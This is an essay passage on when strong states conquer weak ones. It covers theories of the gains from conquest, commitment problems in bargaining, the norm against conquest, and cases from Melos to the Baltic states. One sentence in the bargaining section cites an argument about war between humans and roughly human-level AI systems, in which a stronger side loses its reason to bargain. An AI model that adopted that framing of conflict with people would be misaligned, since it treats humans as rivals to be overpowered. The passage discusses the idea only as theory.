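Peter Liberman (1996) argued in *Does Conquest Pay?* that V need not be low for a modern country. Many scholars had assumed it was, because a nationalist population would resist, strike and sabotage until the occupation cost more than it earned. Liberman studied the German occupations of the two world wars, the French-led occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe, and concluded that ruthless invaders could suppress opposition and force an industrial society to work for them. A rich country has more to take. Its people no longer grow their own food, so an occupier can make them choose between working and starving, and modern technology makes them easier to watch. Liberman considered it a conservative estimate that a conquered economy is worth half as much as a willing ally's.

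Liberman's claim is narrower than the title suggests, because it leaves out the cost of the war itself, sanctions by other countries and the strategic value of territory. He accepts that conquest usually does not pay once the cost of seizing the land and the response of rivals are counted. If he is right, V counts against rich weak states, and they depend heavily on the other terms to be left alone.

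Stephen Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, doubted Liberman's evidence. Liberman could study only countries that an invader had beaten and held, and a population that gives up quickly in battle will probably be easier to exploit afterwards. Liberman's sample includes France in 1940 but not Britain. His only case from after 1945 is also his weakest, since a report that reached the Soviet premier in 1988 put Soviet subsidies to Eastern Europe at $17 billion a year.

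Brooks also argued that the most advanced economies have become less rewarding to conquer, even if nobody resists. An invader that took a country with a car industry once gained nearly the whole industry. Now it might gain only a transmission factory, while the engines and body panels come from other countries. The factory's foreign customers would soon look for a safer supplier. Firms in different countries also share much of their research, so an invader may capture only part of a technology.

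The shift towards knowledge-based work further reduces what an occupier can gain. Some skilled people can leave, and investors won't risk money on new products under a ruler who may confiscate the profits. The occupier also has to supervise people whose effort is hard to observe, and close supervision tends to reduce invention. Brooks concedes that none of these arguments is decisive alone, and they rest more on reasoning than on measurement. Liberman's evidence seems the better guide to what an occupier can take in the first few years, while Brooks's reasoning seems more useful for judging what would be left after twenty.

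The two accounts suggest that small states face different risks. Most of the money in Luxembourg's investment funds belongs to people elsewhere, who would try to move it at the first sign of trouble. When Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990, its forces searched the computers of Kuwait City's banks and found that the cash had already gone abroad. They did capture the oil fields, which, like Iceland's fish and rivers and Qatar's gas, could not be moved.

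A highly productive country also gives up more when it diverts people and capital to an occupation, but it needs fewer of them to win. Which effect is larger depends on whether its innovations mainly improve weapons or civilian production. Since 1950, most investment in innovation has been civilian, which has made conquest less attractive to rich countries. A technology that improved weapons faster than civilian production could reverse this.

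V can also have little to do with wealth. Luxembourg's railways were valuable to Germany in 1914 because of the war Germany was about to fight. A poor country, or one whose wealth would vanish under occupation, may still have a mountain pass or an airfield that a strong state wants enough to take it.

### Punishment by rivals

Rival great powers are the oldest source of S. In balance-of-power theory, states arm themselves or form alliances against whoever threatens to become too strong. A conquest that strengthens one power alarms the others, so a weak state benefits from their rivalry even if nobody cares about it for its own sake. Luxembourg owed its guarantee of 1867 to such rivalry. S can also be increased by the norm against conquest, the shared expectation that states do not take other states or their territory by force. This norm can give countries with no direct stake a reason to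 object.

However, punishment deters a state only if it adds to what the state would otherwise face. Germany declared war on Russia the day before it occupied Luxembourg and on France the day after. It was going to fight both anyway, so taking Luxembourg added very little to S, and the promise of punishment was weakest when Luxembourg most needed it.

Rivalry between great powers can also raise the value of a weak state's territory, as it did for Iceland in 1940. When moving first gives a large advantage, a power that would have preferred to leave a small country alone may seize it to keep the other side from doing so first. So rivalry is good for a weak state while each power can deter the other, but it can become very bad for the weak state when they expect to fight.

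### Why a hegemon might bind itself

R matters most to a state that leads many others. In *After Victory*, John Ikenberry (2000) asks what a country does when a great war leaves it much stronger than everyone else. It can dominate the others, abandon them, or practise what he calls strategic restraint, building institutions that limit its own freedom as well as theirs. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, so they are reluctant to commit themselves unless the leader does too. The leader gives up some immediate gains in return for cooperation on favourable terms and an order that may last after its power declines.

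Ikenberry compares such an order to a constitution, because both limit what he calls the "returns to power". Under a constitution, a party that loses an election loses office for a few years but keeps its property and its chance of winning next time. An international order can work similarly, though more weakly, if the strong can't turn each advantage into a permanent one.

Ikenberry's main example is the United States, which led the creation of the United Nations, the IMF, the World Bank and NATO between 1944 and 1951. It tried to take on as few obligations as it could, but its partners still gained some say. He thinks democracies make more believable promises because foreigners can follow their debates and press their case with many officials. A proposal for a general security guarantee failed in 1815 mainly because the states of the time could not bind themselves. Russia's policy, for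 example, depended on Tsar Alexander's changing enthusiasms.

David Lake describes the relationship between a dominant state and weaker ones as an exchange. The dominant state supplies order, which includes protection from violence and some security for property and agreements. In return, weaker states accept its right to command them on certain matters. The range of these matters varies and is widest in an empire. Lake's *Escape from the State of Nature* (2007) found that subordinate states spend significantly less of their GDP on defence than others do. His *Regional hierarchy* (2009) adds that they are more open to trade, that their patron is more likely to help them in a crisis, and that they are more likely to join its wars, though often only in name.

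Iceland fits this description. In 2003 its government joined the list of countries supporting the American invasion of Iraq, but the United States still withdrew its jets from Keflavik three years later. In Lake's account, a patron has to protect its clients often enough for them to think the arrangement worthwhile, but it has good reason not to promise protection unconditionally, because a client certain of rescue might take reckless risks.

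R is what a patron loses when other clients see it break its side of the exchange. If the United States seized Iceland, it would gain some fish and electricity, and an airfield it can already use. Every other ally would have a reason to arm itself, restrict American bases or look for another protector. T is also high, because an independent Iceland already supplies most of what a conqueror would want.

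T also includes the gains from trade. But V and T are both likely to be small when the neighbour is tiny. Taking all of Luxembourg's output would add very little to Germany's, but Germany sells more than half its exports to other EU members, and annexing one would alarm the others. Small size can therefore be an advantage, because the gain from conquest shrinks faster than the reaction of other states. The exception is a target so obscure that no other state reacts.

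### The commitment problem

The test compares gains and losses at one moment, but a promise of restraint has to hold for much longer. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the point that fighting destroys part of what the two sides want, so there is generally some settlement that both would prefer to a war.

The settlement may be very unequal. Suppose a strong state has a 95% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize. By fighting, it can expect 76% of the original prize (0.95 × 0.8), and the weak state can expect 4%. Both states therefore do better under any peaceful division that leaves the weak state with between 4% and 24%, so peace is rational even though the weak state gets less than a quarter of the prize.

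Bargaining can still fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. It can also fail because of a commitment problem, where a strong party cannot make a believable promise not to exploit greater strength later. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces several kinds of war to this problem and argues that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power.

In a simple two-period example, two states share an income of 10 this year and 100 over all the years after that. If they fight now, the war destroys a fifth of the total, leaving 88, and each state has a 50% chance of winning all of it. Each can therefore expect 44 from fighting. An equal split without war would give each of them 55, so both prefer to split.

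Now suppose that from next year one of them would win a war with 90% probability. It could then expect to gain 72 of the remaining 100 by fighting (0.9 × 80), so it would not settle for less, whatever it had promised earlier. That would leave the other state with at most 28, or 38 if the rising state also handed over the entire 10 this year. The declining state does better by attacking now, with an expected gain of 44. Both states lose an agreement worth 55 to each, because nobody could enforce the later part of it.

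Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when the amount one side can secure by fighting rises in a single step by more than the fighting would waste. Here that amount rises by 28, from 44 to 72, and a war now would waste 22. If the rising state's later chance of victory were 80%, the amount would rise by only 20, and the two sides could still reach a peaceful bargain.

Gradual shifts in power are less likely to cause war, but they can still ruin the weaker side. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that also makes its owner stronger. If each transfer changes the military balance only slightly, they never fight. The stronger state keeps demanding a little more, each time just little enough that the weaker one would rather concede than fight, so the weaker state steadily loses territory during a long peace.

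A very small state can usually no longer gain anything from a preventive war, so the commitment problem more often leads to its exploitation than to war. The value of a promise to such a state depends entirely on S, R and T. A country that is losing power but can still hurt or help the stronger side is more like the declining state in the example. The early bargain that Forethought proposes for the middle powers will help them only if the promises they get would still be kept after they lose their leverage.

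Bargaining may become irrelevant if the gap in power grows large enough. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same theory to a possible conflict between people and AI systems of roughly human-level power. It leaves out vastly stronger systems, because models of bargaining don't apply when the gap is like that between people and the ants they step on. As the gap widens, the stronger side's losses from fighting approach zero, and so does its reason to offer anything.

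A state may go to war even when its leaders judge the national interest correctly. Powell shows that a ruling faction can prefer war if victory would help it stay in power, even though the country as a whole would be worse off. A state may also attack because it expects permanent deterrence to take more resources than one attempt to remove the threat. Iceland threatens nobody, so no state has this second reason to attack it, but a leader who wants a victory may still find a weak target attractive.

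### Do institutions restrain the strong?

Realists explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, and many of them would say that Ikenberry has mistaken an effect for a cause. Ikenberry himself describes Robert Gilpin's version of their case, in which the winners of a great war write rules that suit them and the rules last until power shifts again. He also describes Kenneth Waltz's theory, in which international institutions have hardly any role. If the realists are right, a hegemon follows its own rules because it has little reason to break them, and a small state that trusts the rules is relying on the hegemon's current interests.

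This view predicted that without the Soviet threat, NATO would weaken and Germany and Japan would begin to compete with the United States. By 2000 neither had happened, even though the United States led its nearest rival by more than any leading state had in three centuries. Ikenberry's *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (1998) attributes this stability to binding institutions and American restraint.

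Some realists replied that the United States was too strong to oppose. The calm of the 1990s fits that explanation about as well as Ikenberry's, so NATO's survival is weaker evidence than it first appears. The American withdrawal from Keflavik favours the realists, since the alliance lasted but the United States put less effort into Iceland as the Soviet threat declined. The Icesave judgment favours Ikenberry, because two stronger countries lost in court to a weaker one and accepted the result, though much less was at stake than in a war.

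The American threats against Greenland in January 2026 were a harder test, because Denmark is a founding member of NATO and the United States had done the most to build the alliance. The threats show that a hegemon may still consider annexing a fellow member's territory. Rubio's reassurances in Reykjavik that October suggest that Washington still saw some value in its allies' trust. Ikenberry had already conceded in *Why the Liberal World Order Will Survive* that the American-led order was in crisis, though he expected it to last.

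Institutions can matter even in a theory that starts from power. In Monteiro and Debs's *An Economic Theory of War* (2018), weaker institutional constraints on a powerful state make the commitment problem worse and war more likely. Institutions can help by exposing broken promises and helping the powerful state's partners respond together. They help much less if those partners have nothing left to withhold.

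Ikenberry argues that a very unequal distribution of power can make a bargain easier, because the leader can do without short-term gains and the weaker states are eager for any limits on its power. But the leader bargains partly to secure a favourable order that will survive its decline. A state that expected to stay far ahead permanently would have less need for that insurance, and its partners would have less to offer in exchange.

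## How far the rule against conquest protects weak states

Until the twentieth century, a state that won a war could usually keep the territory it had taken, and other governments would eventually recognise its title. The norm against conquest made such seizures an offence. It gives other governments a reason to object, and it may keep the leaders of stronger neighbours from considering annexation at all.

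### From the League of Nations to the UN Charter

In the League of Nations Covenant of 1919, members promised to respect each other's territory and defend it against outside attack. In the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, governments renounced war as an instrument of national policy. Neither promise was backed by force. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, Italy conquered Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Germany annexed Austria in 1938. The League reversed none of this.

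The United Nations Charter of 1945 bans the threat or use of force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any ...". The United States pushed hard for the ban. Fazal (2022) points out in *The Return of Conquest?* that American presidents had long found it easy to support such a ban, because the country had already finished its own expansion, including the capture of Native American land. Newly independent states wrote similar promises into the founding documents of the Arab League and the Organization of African Unity. African governments had a practical motive, since colonial powers had drawn most of their borders with little regard for who lived there, and reopening one border would have invited claims on the others.

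The rule against conquest grew out of a narrower one. According to *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich, 2025), European powers took no territory from each other's formal colonies between 1815 and 1914, while they conquered peoples they considered uncivilised. After 1945 the ban covered every recognised state.

### Which states die

Tanisha Fazal, a political scientist, made the first systematic study of how states disappear. She defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. This definition covers long occupations and voluntary mergers as well as annexation. Bhutan came close to meeting it under its 1949 treaty with India.

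Fazal's book *State Death* reports that about half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist. The share is lower if states founded since then are included. Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of student notes on her earlier article, counts 202 states, 50 of which had died by 1992, 35 of them violently. Between 1816 and 1945, a state disappeared every three years on average, when there were only about a third as many states as there are now. The same risk per state today would mean about one death a year.

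In *State Death in the International System*, Fazal (2004) used event history analysis to estimate how a state's risk of dying in a given year varied with its circumstances. She classed a state as a buffer state if it lay between two long-standing rivals with no ocean separating them. She also took account of each state's alliances, its material power (measured by an index of military, industrial and population size) and whether the year fell after 1945.

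Her three main findings, with the estimates for violent deaths that the Knowt notes give, were:

- Buffer states died more often, with about 2.4 times the yearly risk of other states.
- Violent state death almost stopped after 1945, when the yearly risk fell to about 6% of its earlier level.
- Power predicted survival poorly. Neither power nor alliances had a clear effect on the risk of violent death.

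If an ordinary state before 1945 had a 0.3% chance of violent death each year, its chance over fifty years would be about 14%, and a buffer state's would be about 30%. After 1945, the fifty-year chances would be about 1% for an ordinary state and 2% for a buffer state.

The finding on power is good news for weak states, but it doesn't show that armies are useless. Poland was one of the largest countries in Europe when its neighbours began to carve it up, while many weaker states survived because nobody nearby wanted to take them. If strong states tend to have more dangerous neighbours, the benefit of their strength will be hard to see in the data. The study also covers only 35 violent state deaths, so it could easily miss a moderate effect.

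The sample also leaves out many of the weakest states. It generally includes only those with diplomatic recognition and at least 500,000 people, although states could also qualify through membership of the League of Nations or the United Nations. Luxembourg, which Germany occupied in 1914, was below the population threshold, with about 260,000 people. Most of the African and Asian societies that European empires conquered lacked diplomatic recognition. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Sindh and Punjab but never set up diplomatic missions there, and Fazal notes that this slight often came before an invasion. So the finding that power matters little is based on states that the great powers had already accepted as states.

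About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back, and Fazal identifies nationalist resistance as an important predictor of their return. Luxembourg was restored a little over four years after the invasion of 1940, but Poland's restoration took 123 years.

### Why rivals endanger the state between them

Britain sent troops to Iceland in 1940 because it feared that Germany would get there first. A buffer state risks being invaded by either neighbour for the same reason, since neither can credibly promise the other that it will stay out. The buffer state can do little to solve this commitment problem.

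An example with invented numbers shows how quickly restraint can collapse. Suppose an independent buffer is worth 3 to each rival, seizing it is worth 2 because occupation is costly, and letting the other side seize it is worth 0. The expected value of holding back is 3 multiplied by the probability that the other side also holds back, which exceeds the certain 2 only if that probability is above two-thirds. At 70% confidence, both leave the buffer alone. If a crisis lowers their confidence to 60%, both prefer to seize it, even though both would be better off if it stayed independent. Each also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which lowers confidence further.

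Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland in three stages, partly so that none would be left out while the others gained. Polish reforms and alliances did not save the country. Japan annexed Korea in 1910 after wars with China and Russia. Small states were not always safe even when an ocean separated the rival powers. The United States occupied the Dominican Republic in 1916 partly because it feared that Germany might gain a foothold in the Caribbean.

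Luxembourg stopped being a buffer between rivals when France and West Germany ended their rivalry. Based on Fazal's findings, that change alone should have made it much safer, regardless of how much the norm against conquest helped.

### A norm, or fear of war?

Scholars agree that conquests of whole states became rare after 1945, but they disagree about why. Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, attributes this mainly to a rule that states must not use force to change borders. In his account, the rule emerged between 1919 and 1945, was generally accepted by 1975 and has been firmly established since. He found that about 80% of territorial wars before 1945 ended with land changing hands, compared with about 30% afterwards.

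If the norm explains this, its effects should grow as more states sign up to it. Hensel and Frederick (2017), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm and Interstate Territorial Claims*, tested this by counting treaty promises and comparing them with data on territorial claims from 1816 to 2001. As general promises to respect other states' territory became more common, governments made fewer new claims, and existing claims were less likely to end in conquest. But narrower promises not to take land by force were associated with more new claims, and neither kind of promise clearly reduced how often claims led to military confrontations. Treaties may also be partly a result of peace, since governments that no longer want their neighbours' land can easily renounce it.

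Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, collected more complete data on attempted conquests and found that attempts to take whole states did become rare, but attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. More recently, they have tended to seize a small area quickly and then try to avoid a war. They increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison.

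This gamble can fail. In April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, which had about 1,800 inhabitants and a few dozen British marines. Argentina's rulers did not expect Britain to fight for the islands, but it sent a fleet and took them back.

The norm against conquest forbids seizing an islet as well as a whole country. If it were the main restraint, small seizures should have declined along with large ones. Altman finds that seizures of thinly populated, undefended places have not declined, and infers that states are avoiding war more than they are respecting borders. He sees the decline of conquest as a result of the decline of war.

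A defender of Zacher could reply that the norm affects which seizures start a war. Governments may tolerate the loss of an islet but fight for a whole country because they think ending a state is much worse. If so, the fear of war comes partly from the norm. That seems plausible, and Altman's data can't easily rule it out.

Iceland has few inhabitants and no garrison, so it resembles the places that attackers now prefer. Its safety depends heavily on why other states refrain from conquest. If they respect borders, Iceland is protected by being a state. If they are restrained by fear of war, it needs someone willing to fight for it, and its NATO membership is much more valuable than its seat at the United Nations.

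Douglas Lemke's *How States Die* (2025) also challenges the claim that the norm against conquest protects states. Lemke studied both recognised states and "territorial contenders", which Gleditsch explains in a note on the book are organisations that control territory without outside recognition, such as Somaliland or rebels who can keep a government out of part of its country. In the chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States*, Lemke tests the claim using only the developing world. He finds that deaths became less likely after 1945 among contenders, but that sovereign states, which the norm is supposed to protect, were no safer than before.

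Lemke attributes the contradiction with earlier studies to his sample, because their result disappears when the developed world is left out. This suggests that much of the improvement was in Europe, which counts against the idea that the norm protected weak states equally everywhere. The evidence isn't decisive, though, because the developing world had few recognised states before 1945 and therefore few state deaths from which to measure a decline.

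### Nuclear weapons, American power and trade

Nuclear weapons appeared at almost the same time as the UN Charter. They make an attack on a nuclear power or its allies extremely dangerous, which helps to explain why nobody tried to conquer a NATO member during the Cold War. They explain much less where no nuclear power was involved. Latin American governments had settled most of their border disputes by the 1930s, and African states have mostly kept their colonial borders without any nuclear guarantee. Nuclear weapons can also protect an aggressor by making others afraid to intervene.

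American power is hard to separate from the norm. Fazal argues that the United States imposed the norm on the world, and warns that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences change. But American enforcement was selective. In December 1975 Indonesia invaded East Timor, which had declared its independence from Portugal nine days earlier. The UN Security Council called for withdrawal, but the United States kept arming Indonesia, a Cold War partner, and the occupation lasted until 1999.

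One explanation for the decline of conquest is that trade lets a country buy what it once had to seize. This fits Western Europe and Japan well, but trade was also extensive before 1914 and didn't prevent the First World War. The explanation works least well for states whose wealth comes mainly from natural resources.

As with Luxembourg, Western Europe's long peace isn't enough to separate these causes. Regions with fewer American guarantees and no nuclear protection provide better evidence. Lemke's result suggests that the norm had less effect there, while Africa's stable borders suggest that a shared interest in leaving borders alone can do much to keep them stable.

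### Kuwait

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Kuwait had fewer than 25,000 troops against an Iraqi army of nearly a million, and the country fell within about two days. Iraq announced its annexation of Kuwait on 8 August, and the UN Security Council unanimously declared the annexation void the next day. The council also imposed sanctions, and in November it authorised member states to use force. A coalition led by the United States, including more than 500,000 American troops, began bombing in January 1991 and drove Iraq out by the end of February. Kuwait regained its government, borders and oil fields.

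Kuwait is the clearest case of other states enforcing the rule for a country too weak to defend itself. It did not even have a defence treaty with the United States. According to Al Majalla's *Are land grabs becoming the norm in today's world?*, President George H. W. Bush intervened to show that Washington would not permit annexation by conquest.

Bush had other reasons. With Kuwait, Iraq controlled roughly a fifth of the world's proven oil reserves, and its army stood on the border of Saudi Arabia, which had about another quarter. At the start of a secret directive he signed just before the war, Bush called access to Gulf oil vital to American security. Even so, the Senate authorised the war by only 52 votes to 47.

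Other conditions were also unusually favourable. Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union, in its last full year, chose not to use its veto. Saudi Arabia provided bases, and other governments paid most of the war's cost.

Other states probably would not have used force to rescue Kuwait if it had had no oil. The norm against conquest made it easier to assemble a coalition, but the United States, its strongest member, was willing to lead it because of oil. Without that interest, the norm would still have led states to condemn the annexation, impose some sanctions and refuse to recognise it, but it is hard to see the Senate approving a major war. The Baltic states are a better guide to what would have followed. The Soviet Union annexed them in 1940, and the United States refused to recognise this for half a century. That kept their legal claim alive and made it easier for them to return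 as states in 1991, but two generations still lived under Soviet rule.

### Attempts on whole states, partial seizures and threats

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the most serious test of the rule against conquest since Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Russian troops tried to take the capital, and President Vladimir Putin had denied for years that Ukraine was a real state. The invasion was unusual among recent violations because Russia tried to capture an entire sovereign country.

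Russia had already annexed Crimea in 2014, and the Western response was limited. In *Tanisha Fazal* (2014), an interview with E-International Relations, Fazal said that Ukraine could be seen as a buffer state between NATO and Russia. She guessed that the West would have responded much more strongly if Russia had tried to take the whole country. As she had guessed, Western governments responded to the 2022 invasion with far harsher sanctions, and they also supplied large quantities of weapons. But no army came to drive the Russians out as one had in Kuwait, in large part because Russia had nuclear weapons. Ukraine survived as a state mainly because its own soldiers fought, which a country without an army could not have done.

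Russia tried to end the Ukrainian state but instead seized a very large part of its territory. It declared four more regions annexed in September 2022 and has occupied about a fifth of the country for most of the war. In the UN General Assembly, 143 governments rejected the annexations and five supported Russia. After returning to office in 2025, Donald Trump suggested that Ukraine give up land to end the war.

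Fazal warned in 2022 that accepting a limited violation might do more lasting damage than rejecting a major one. In *Conquest Is Back* (2025), an essay excerpted by RealClearWorld, she calls the norm against conquest "crumbling" and worries most about international recognition of Russia's gains. International law is an obstacle to such recognition because it treats a treaty as void if one side obtained it through the unlawful use of force. *Ukraine's Territorial Integrity Under Pressure of War and Diplomacy* (2025) examines how this body of law limits peace negotiations. However, governments can treat a border as permanent in practice without formally recognising it.

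Some other partial seizures already have powerful supporters. The United States recognised Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights in 2019 and Morocco's claim to Western Sahara in 2020. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Prohibition of Annexations is Foundational to the World Order* also lists Israeli efforts to annex parts of the West Bank and events in Nagorno-Karabakh as tests of the rule. In September 2023 Azerbaijan retook Nagorno-Karabakh in about a day, and more than 100,000 ethnic Armenians fled. The offensive ended an unrecognised republic but did not violate an international border, because other governments had always considered the land Azerbaijani.

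The most important recent threat of conquest was against Greenland, because it came from the United States, the state that had done most to establish the norm against it. In January 2025 Trump refused to rule out taking the island by force. His renewed threats in 2026 began what *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark* (Sutherland, 2026) calls a monthslong standoff. On 18 September Trump announced an agreement that he said gave the United States "permanent control over security, and all other needs, in Greenland".

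The text the White House published four days later was more modest. It reaffirms Danish sovereignty and Greenland's right to self-determination, according to The Dispute Index's *Trump's Greenland 'permanent control' claim* (2026). It also provides for American defence areas on the island and bars non-NATO countries from building military installations there unless the parties agree otherwise. The agreement has no end date and takes effect only after the necessary parliamentary steps. ABC News' *Denmark's leaders are cautiously optimistic about Trump's announcement of a Greenland deal* (2026) reported that Denmark's foreign minister was cautiously optimistic.

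No land changed hands, and the United States formally accepted the existing border. But Denmark had already let the United States keep a base in Greenland and had offered to discuss more. It is hard to know how much of the new agreement Denmark would have accepted without the threats. If the threats helped at all, other strong states may learn that threatening annexation is a good way to open negotiations.

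Threats do not always lead to concessions or invasion. Venezuela claims about two-thirds of neighbouring Guyana and in December 2023 held a referendum on annexing the area, but did not then conquer it.

### How strong the norm is now

Monica Hakimi, a professor of international law, argues in Columbia Law School's *Professor Monica Hakimi on Territorial Conflict and International Law* that the ban on annexation is at systemic risk because people increasingly doubt that the United States would, should or even could defend existing borders. On this view, which is close to Fazal's, what other governments conclude from American behaviour endangers the ban as much as the behaviour itself.

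Altman's research suggests that less has changed than alarm about the norm implies. His book *Taking Territory*, described in the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), argues that small seizures persisted throughout the period when the norm was supposedly strong. Most borders are also stable for local reasons. About four-fifths of neighbouring pairs of countries have had no territorial dispute for at least twenty years, and new disputes rarely begin after that long. Belgium, for example, is unlikely to try to take Luxembourg if the norm weakens. The states most at risk are those, like Guyana, whose stronger neighbour already claims their land, or those, like Ukraine, whose stronger neighbour denies that they are a separate country.

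Goettlich thinks the rule is more likely to change in how it is applied than to disappear. In the nineteenth century, the great powers showed restraint towards each other but denied the same protection to peoples they ranked lower. A modern version might protect strong states and their allies but give each great power more freedom to act in its own region. That would be worse for small states than the present order, though most of them would probably keep their borders.

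Even where the norm against conquest is strong, a powerful state that wants obedience more than land can leave a weak country's borders alone and still decide who governs it. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 and installed an obedient government without claiming any Hungarian territory, and Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia from 1978. Fazal wrote in 2022 that if Russia installed a puppet government in Kyiv and left the borders alone, the result would be terrible for Ukraine but would not break the norm against conquest as such. The UN Charter forbids such an invasion because it protects political independence as well as territory, but other states have enforced the protection of political independence much less consistently.

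## Why protection failed elsewhere

Kuwait regained its independence within seven months because a powerful coalition fought for it. Many weak states that disappeared also had some protection, such as an ally, a court or a treaty, but it failed for different reasons. No rule restrained Athens when it destroyed Melos in 416 BC. The small territories of the Holy Roman Empire were fairly safe until the empire itself broke down. The Baltic states fell after Germany and the Soviet Union agreed to stop competing over them. Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons in return for promises that obliged nobody to defend it.

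### Melos: no rule and no rescuer

Melos was a small island state in the Aegean founded by Spartan settlers. According to Thucydides, in *The Peloponnesian War*, it refused to join the Athenian empire and stayed neutral in the war between Athens and Sparta until Athenian raids drove it into open hostility. In the summer of 416 BC, during a formal peace between the two powers, Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,000 soldiers to the island. Before attacking, Athens sent envoys who offered to let Melos keep its land if it became an ally and paid tribute.

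Thucydides presents the talks as a dialogue. He was in exile at the time, and nobody knows how much of the dialogue he invented, but it covers most of what a weak state can say to a strong one.

In Thucydides' account, the Melians first appealed to justice. They complained that the Athenians had come as judges in their own cause, so the Melians would face war if they won the argument and slavery if they lost it. The Athenians refused to discuss right and wrong, and no court or third party could make them. They thought such questions mattered only between equals, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must".

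The Melians then appealed to Athens's own interest. They argued that fair treatment protected everyone, and that Athens would need it if its empire ever fell. The Athenians replied that they would take that risk. The Melians also warned that attacking a neutral would turn every other neutral against Athens. The Athenians thought that sparing Melos would harm them instead, because their subjects would take a weak island's independence as a sign that Athens was afraid to attack it. The earlier cost-benefit test included R, the trust that a strong state loses by conquest, and for Athens R had changed sign. Athens ruled allies who wanted to leave, so it valued a reputation for ruthlessness more than one for restraint.

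The Melians put their hope in luck, the gods and Sparta, which they expected to help its own colonists out of kinship and shame. The Athenians answered that Sparta cared about its own advantage and would not cross to an island while Athens controlled the sea. No Spartan force came. Melos held out into the winter and twice captured part of the siege line, but surrendered after someone inside betrayed the city. The Athenians killed the men they captured and sold the women and children as slaves.

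The argument about common protection was better than the envoys thought. When Athens lost the war in 404 BC, Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy the city, but Sparta spared it. The historian Xenophon reports that Athenians had feared being treated as they had treated Melos. Athens had come to need mercy from a stronger power, but twelve years too late to change what it did to Melos. A warning about the distant future does little to restrain a state that expects to stay strong.

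### The Holy Roman Empire: protection until the system broke

The Holy Roman Empire, a loose union covering most of German-speaking Europe, preserved hundreds of tiny states for centuries. Around 1790 it had roughly 300 self-governing territories, including abbeys and towns with only a few thousand inhabitants, as well as about 1,500 estates owned by imperial knights. A law of 1495 banned private wars, and two high courts heard disputes between rulers. The emperor, nearly always a Habsburg from Austria, had a reason to defend the small territories because they usually sided with him against the larger princes.

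Matthias Maass, who has written a history of small states since 1648, argues in the chapter *Power politics and small state survival* that Europe's balance of power was rather accommodating to small states. Its purpose was to check the ambitions of large states rather than to protect small ones, but the Holy Roman Empire gave small states an early form of collective security.

This protection could work even for very weak states. In February 1787 the ruler of Hesse-Kassel, who had one of the best armies in Germany, occupied most of Schaumburg-Lippe, a county of about 20,000 people whose count had just died. The count's widow appealed to the imperial court in Vienna, which ordered the troops out. Prussia and Hanover backed the order, and Hesse-Kassel withdrew within about two months.

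Revolutionary France then defeated Austria and in 1801 took the empire's lands west of the Rhine. The peace treaty entitled the German princes who had lost land there to compensation elsewhere in the empire, mostly from territories ruled by bishops and abbots. France and Russia drew up the main plan. In February 1803 the Diet, the empire's assembly, abolished 112 territories, and more than three million people got new rulers. Only 6 of the 51 free cities kept their independence. Baden gained over seven times as much land as it had lost, and Prussia nearly five times as much.

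In 1806 sixteen states left the Holy Roman Empire for a league under Napoleon's protection and absorbed dozens more small principalities, along with the knights' estates. The emperor dissolved the empire that August. In 1815 the victors over Napoleon reorganised Germany as the German Confederation, which had 39 members. Schaumburg-Lippe was one of them because it had joined Napoleon's league in time.

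In 1803 the Diet changed imperial law and the emperor ratified the change, so the princes could take the small territories legally. Austria was too weak to resist, and Prussia, which had helped to enforce the court's order in 1787, now had a share in the proceeds. A small territory's vote in the Diet did little to protect it once the larger members wanted its land and a foreign power was offering it to them.

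### The Baltic states: the strong agreed among themselves

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania became independent after the First World War, when Germany and Russia were too weak to prevent it. In the 1930s they took most of the precautions available to a small state. They belonged to the League of Nations, signed non-aggression treaties with Germany and the Soviet Union, and declared themselves neutral. Hostility between the two powers also protected them, since neither wanted the other to control the Baltic coast.

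That protection disappeared on 23 August 1939, when Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression treaty with a secret protocol dividing eastern Europe between them. Germany conceded Estonia and Latvia to the Soviet sphere, and a month later traded Lithuania for a larger share of Poland.

The Soviet Union made its demands in steps. In September, with troops massed on the border, it demanded bases in Estonia, whose government signed a mutual assistance treaty on the 28th. Latvia and Lithuania signed similar treaties within two weeks. The Soviet Union promised in the treaties to respect each country's sovereignty, but the Estonian treaty also allowed it to station about 25,000 soldiers there, more than Estonia's peacetime army of about 16,000.

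In mid-June 1940, as German troops were entering Paris, Moscow accused all three Baltic governments of plotting against it and gave them a few hours to accept new cabinets and unlimited Soviet forces, and they gave in. In July, voters could choose only from a single approved list, and by 6 August the Soviet Union had annexed all three countries. These steps closely resemble the gradual demands in Fearon's model.

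The great powers' bargain did not by itself settle Finland's fate. The secret protocol had assigned Finland to the Soviet sphere too, but it rejected Moscow's demands and fought for 105 days in the winter of 1939–40. It lost about 25,000 soldiers and a tenth of its territory but remained independent. The Baltic governments may not have been able to do the same, since Finland had over three times Estonia's population and terrain that was much easier to defend.

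Great powers can benefit a small state by agreeing to leave it alone, as Luxembourg's guarantee of 1867 showed, but the state has very little defence if they agree on who gets it. *Small state survival in a system of collective hegemony* (Maass, 2017) attributes much of the nineteenth century's loss of small states to the great powers forming a cartel and later splitting into two hostile camps.

### The Budapest Memorandum: a weaker promise than it looked

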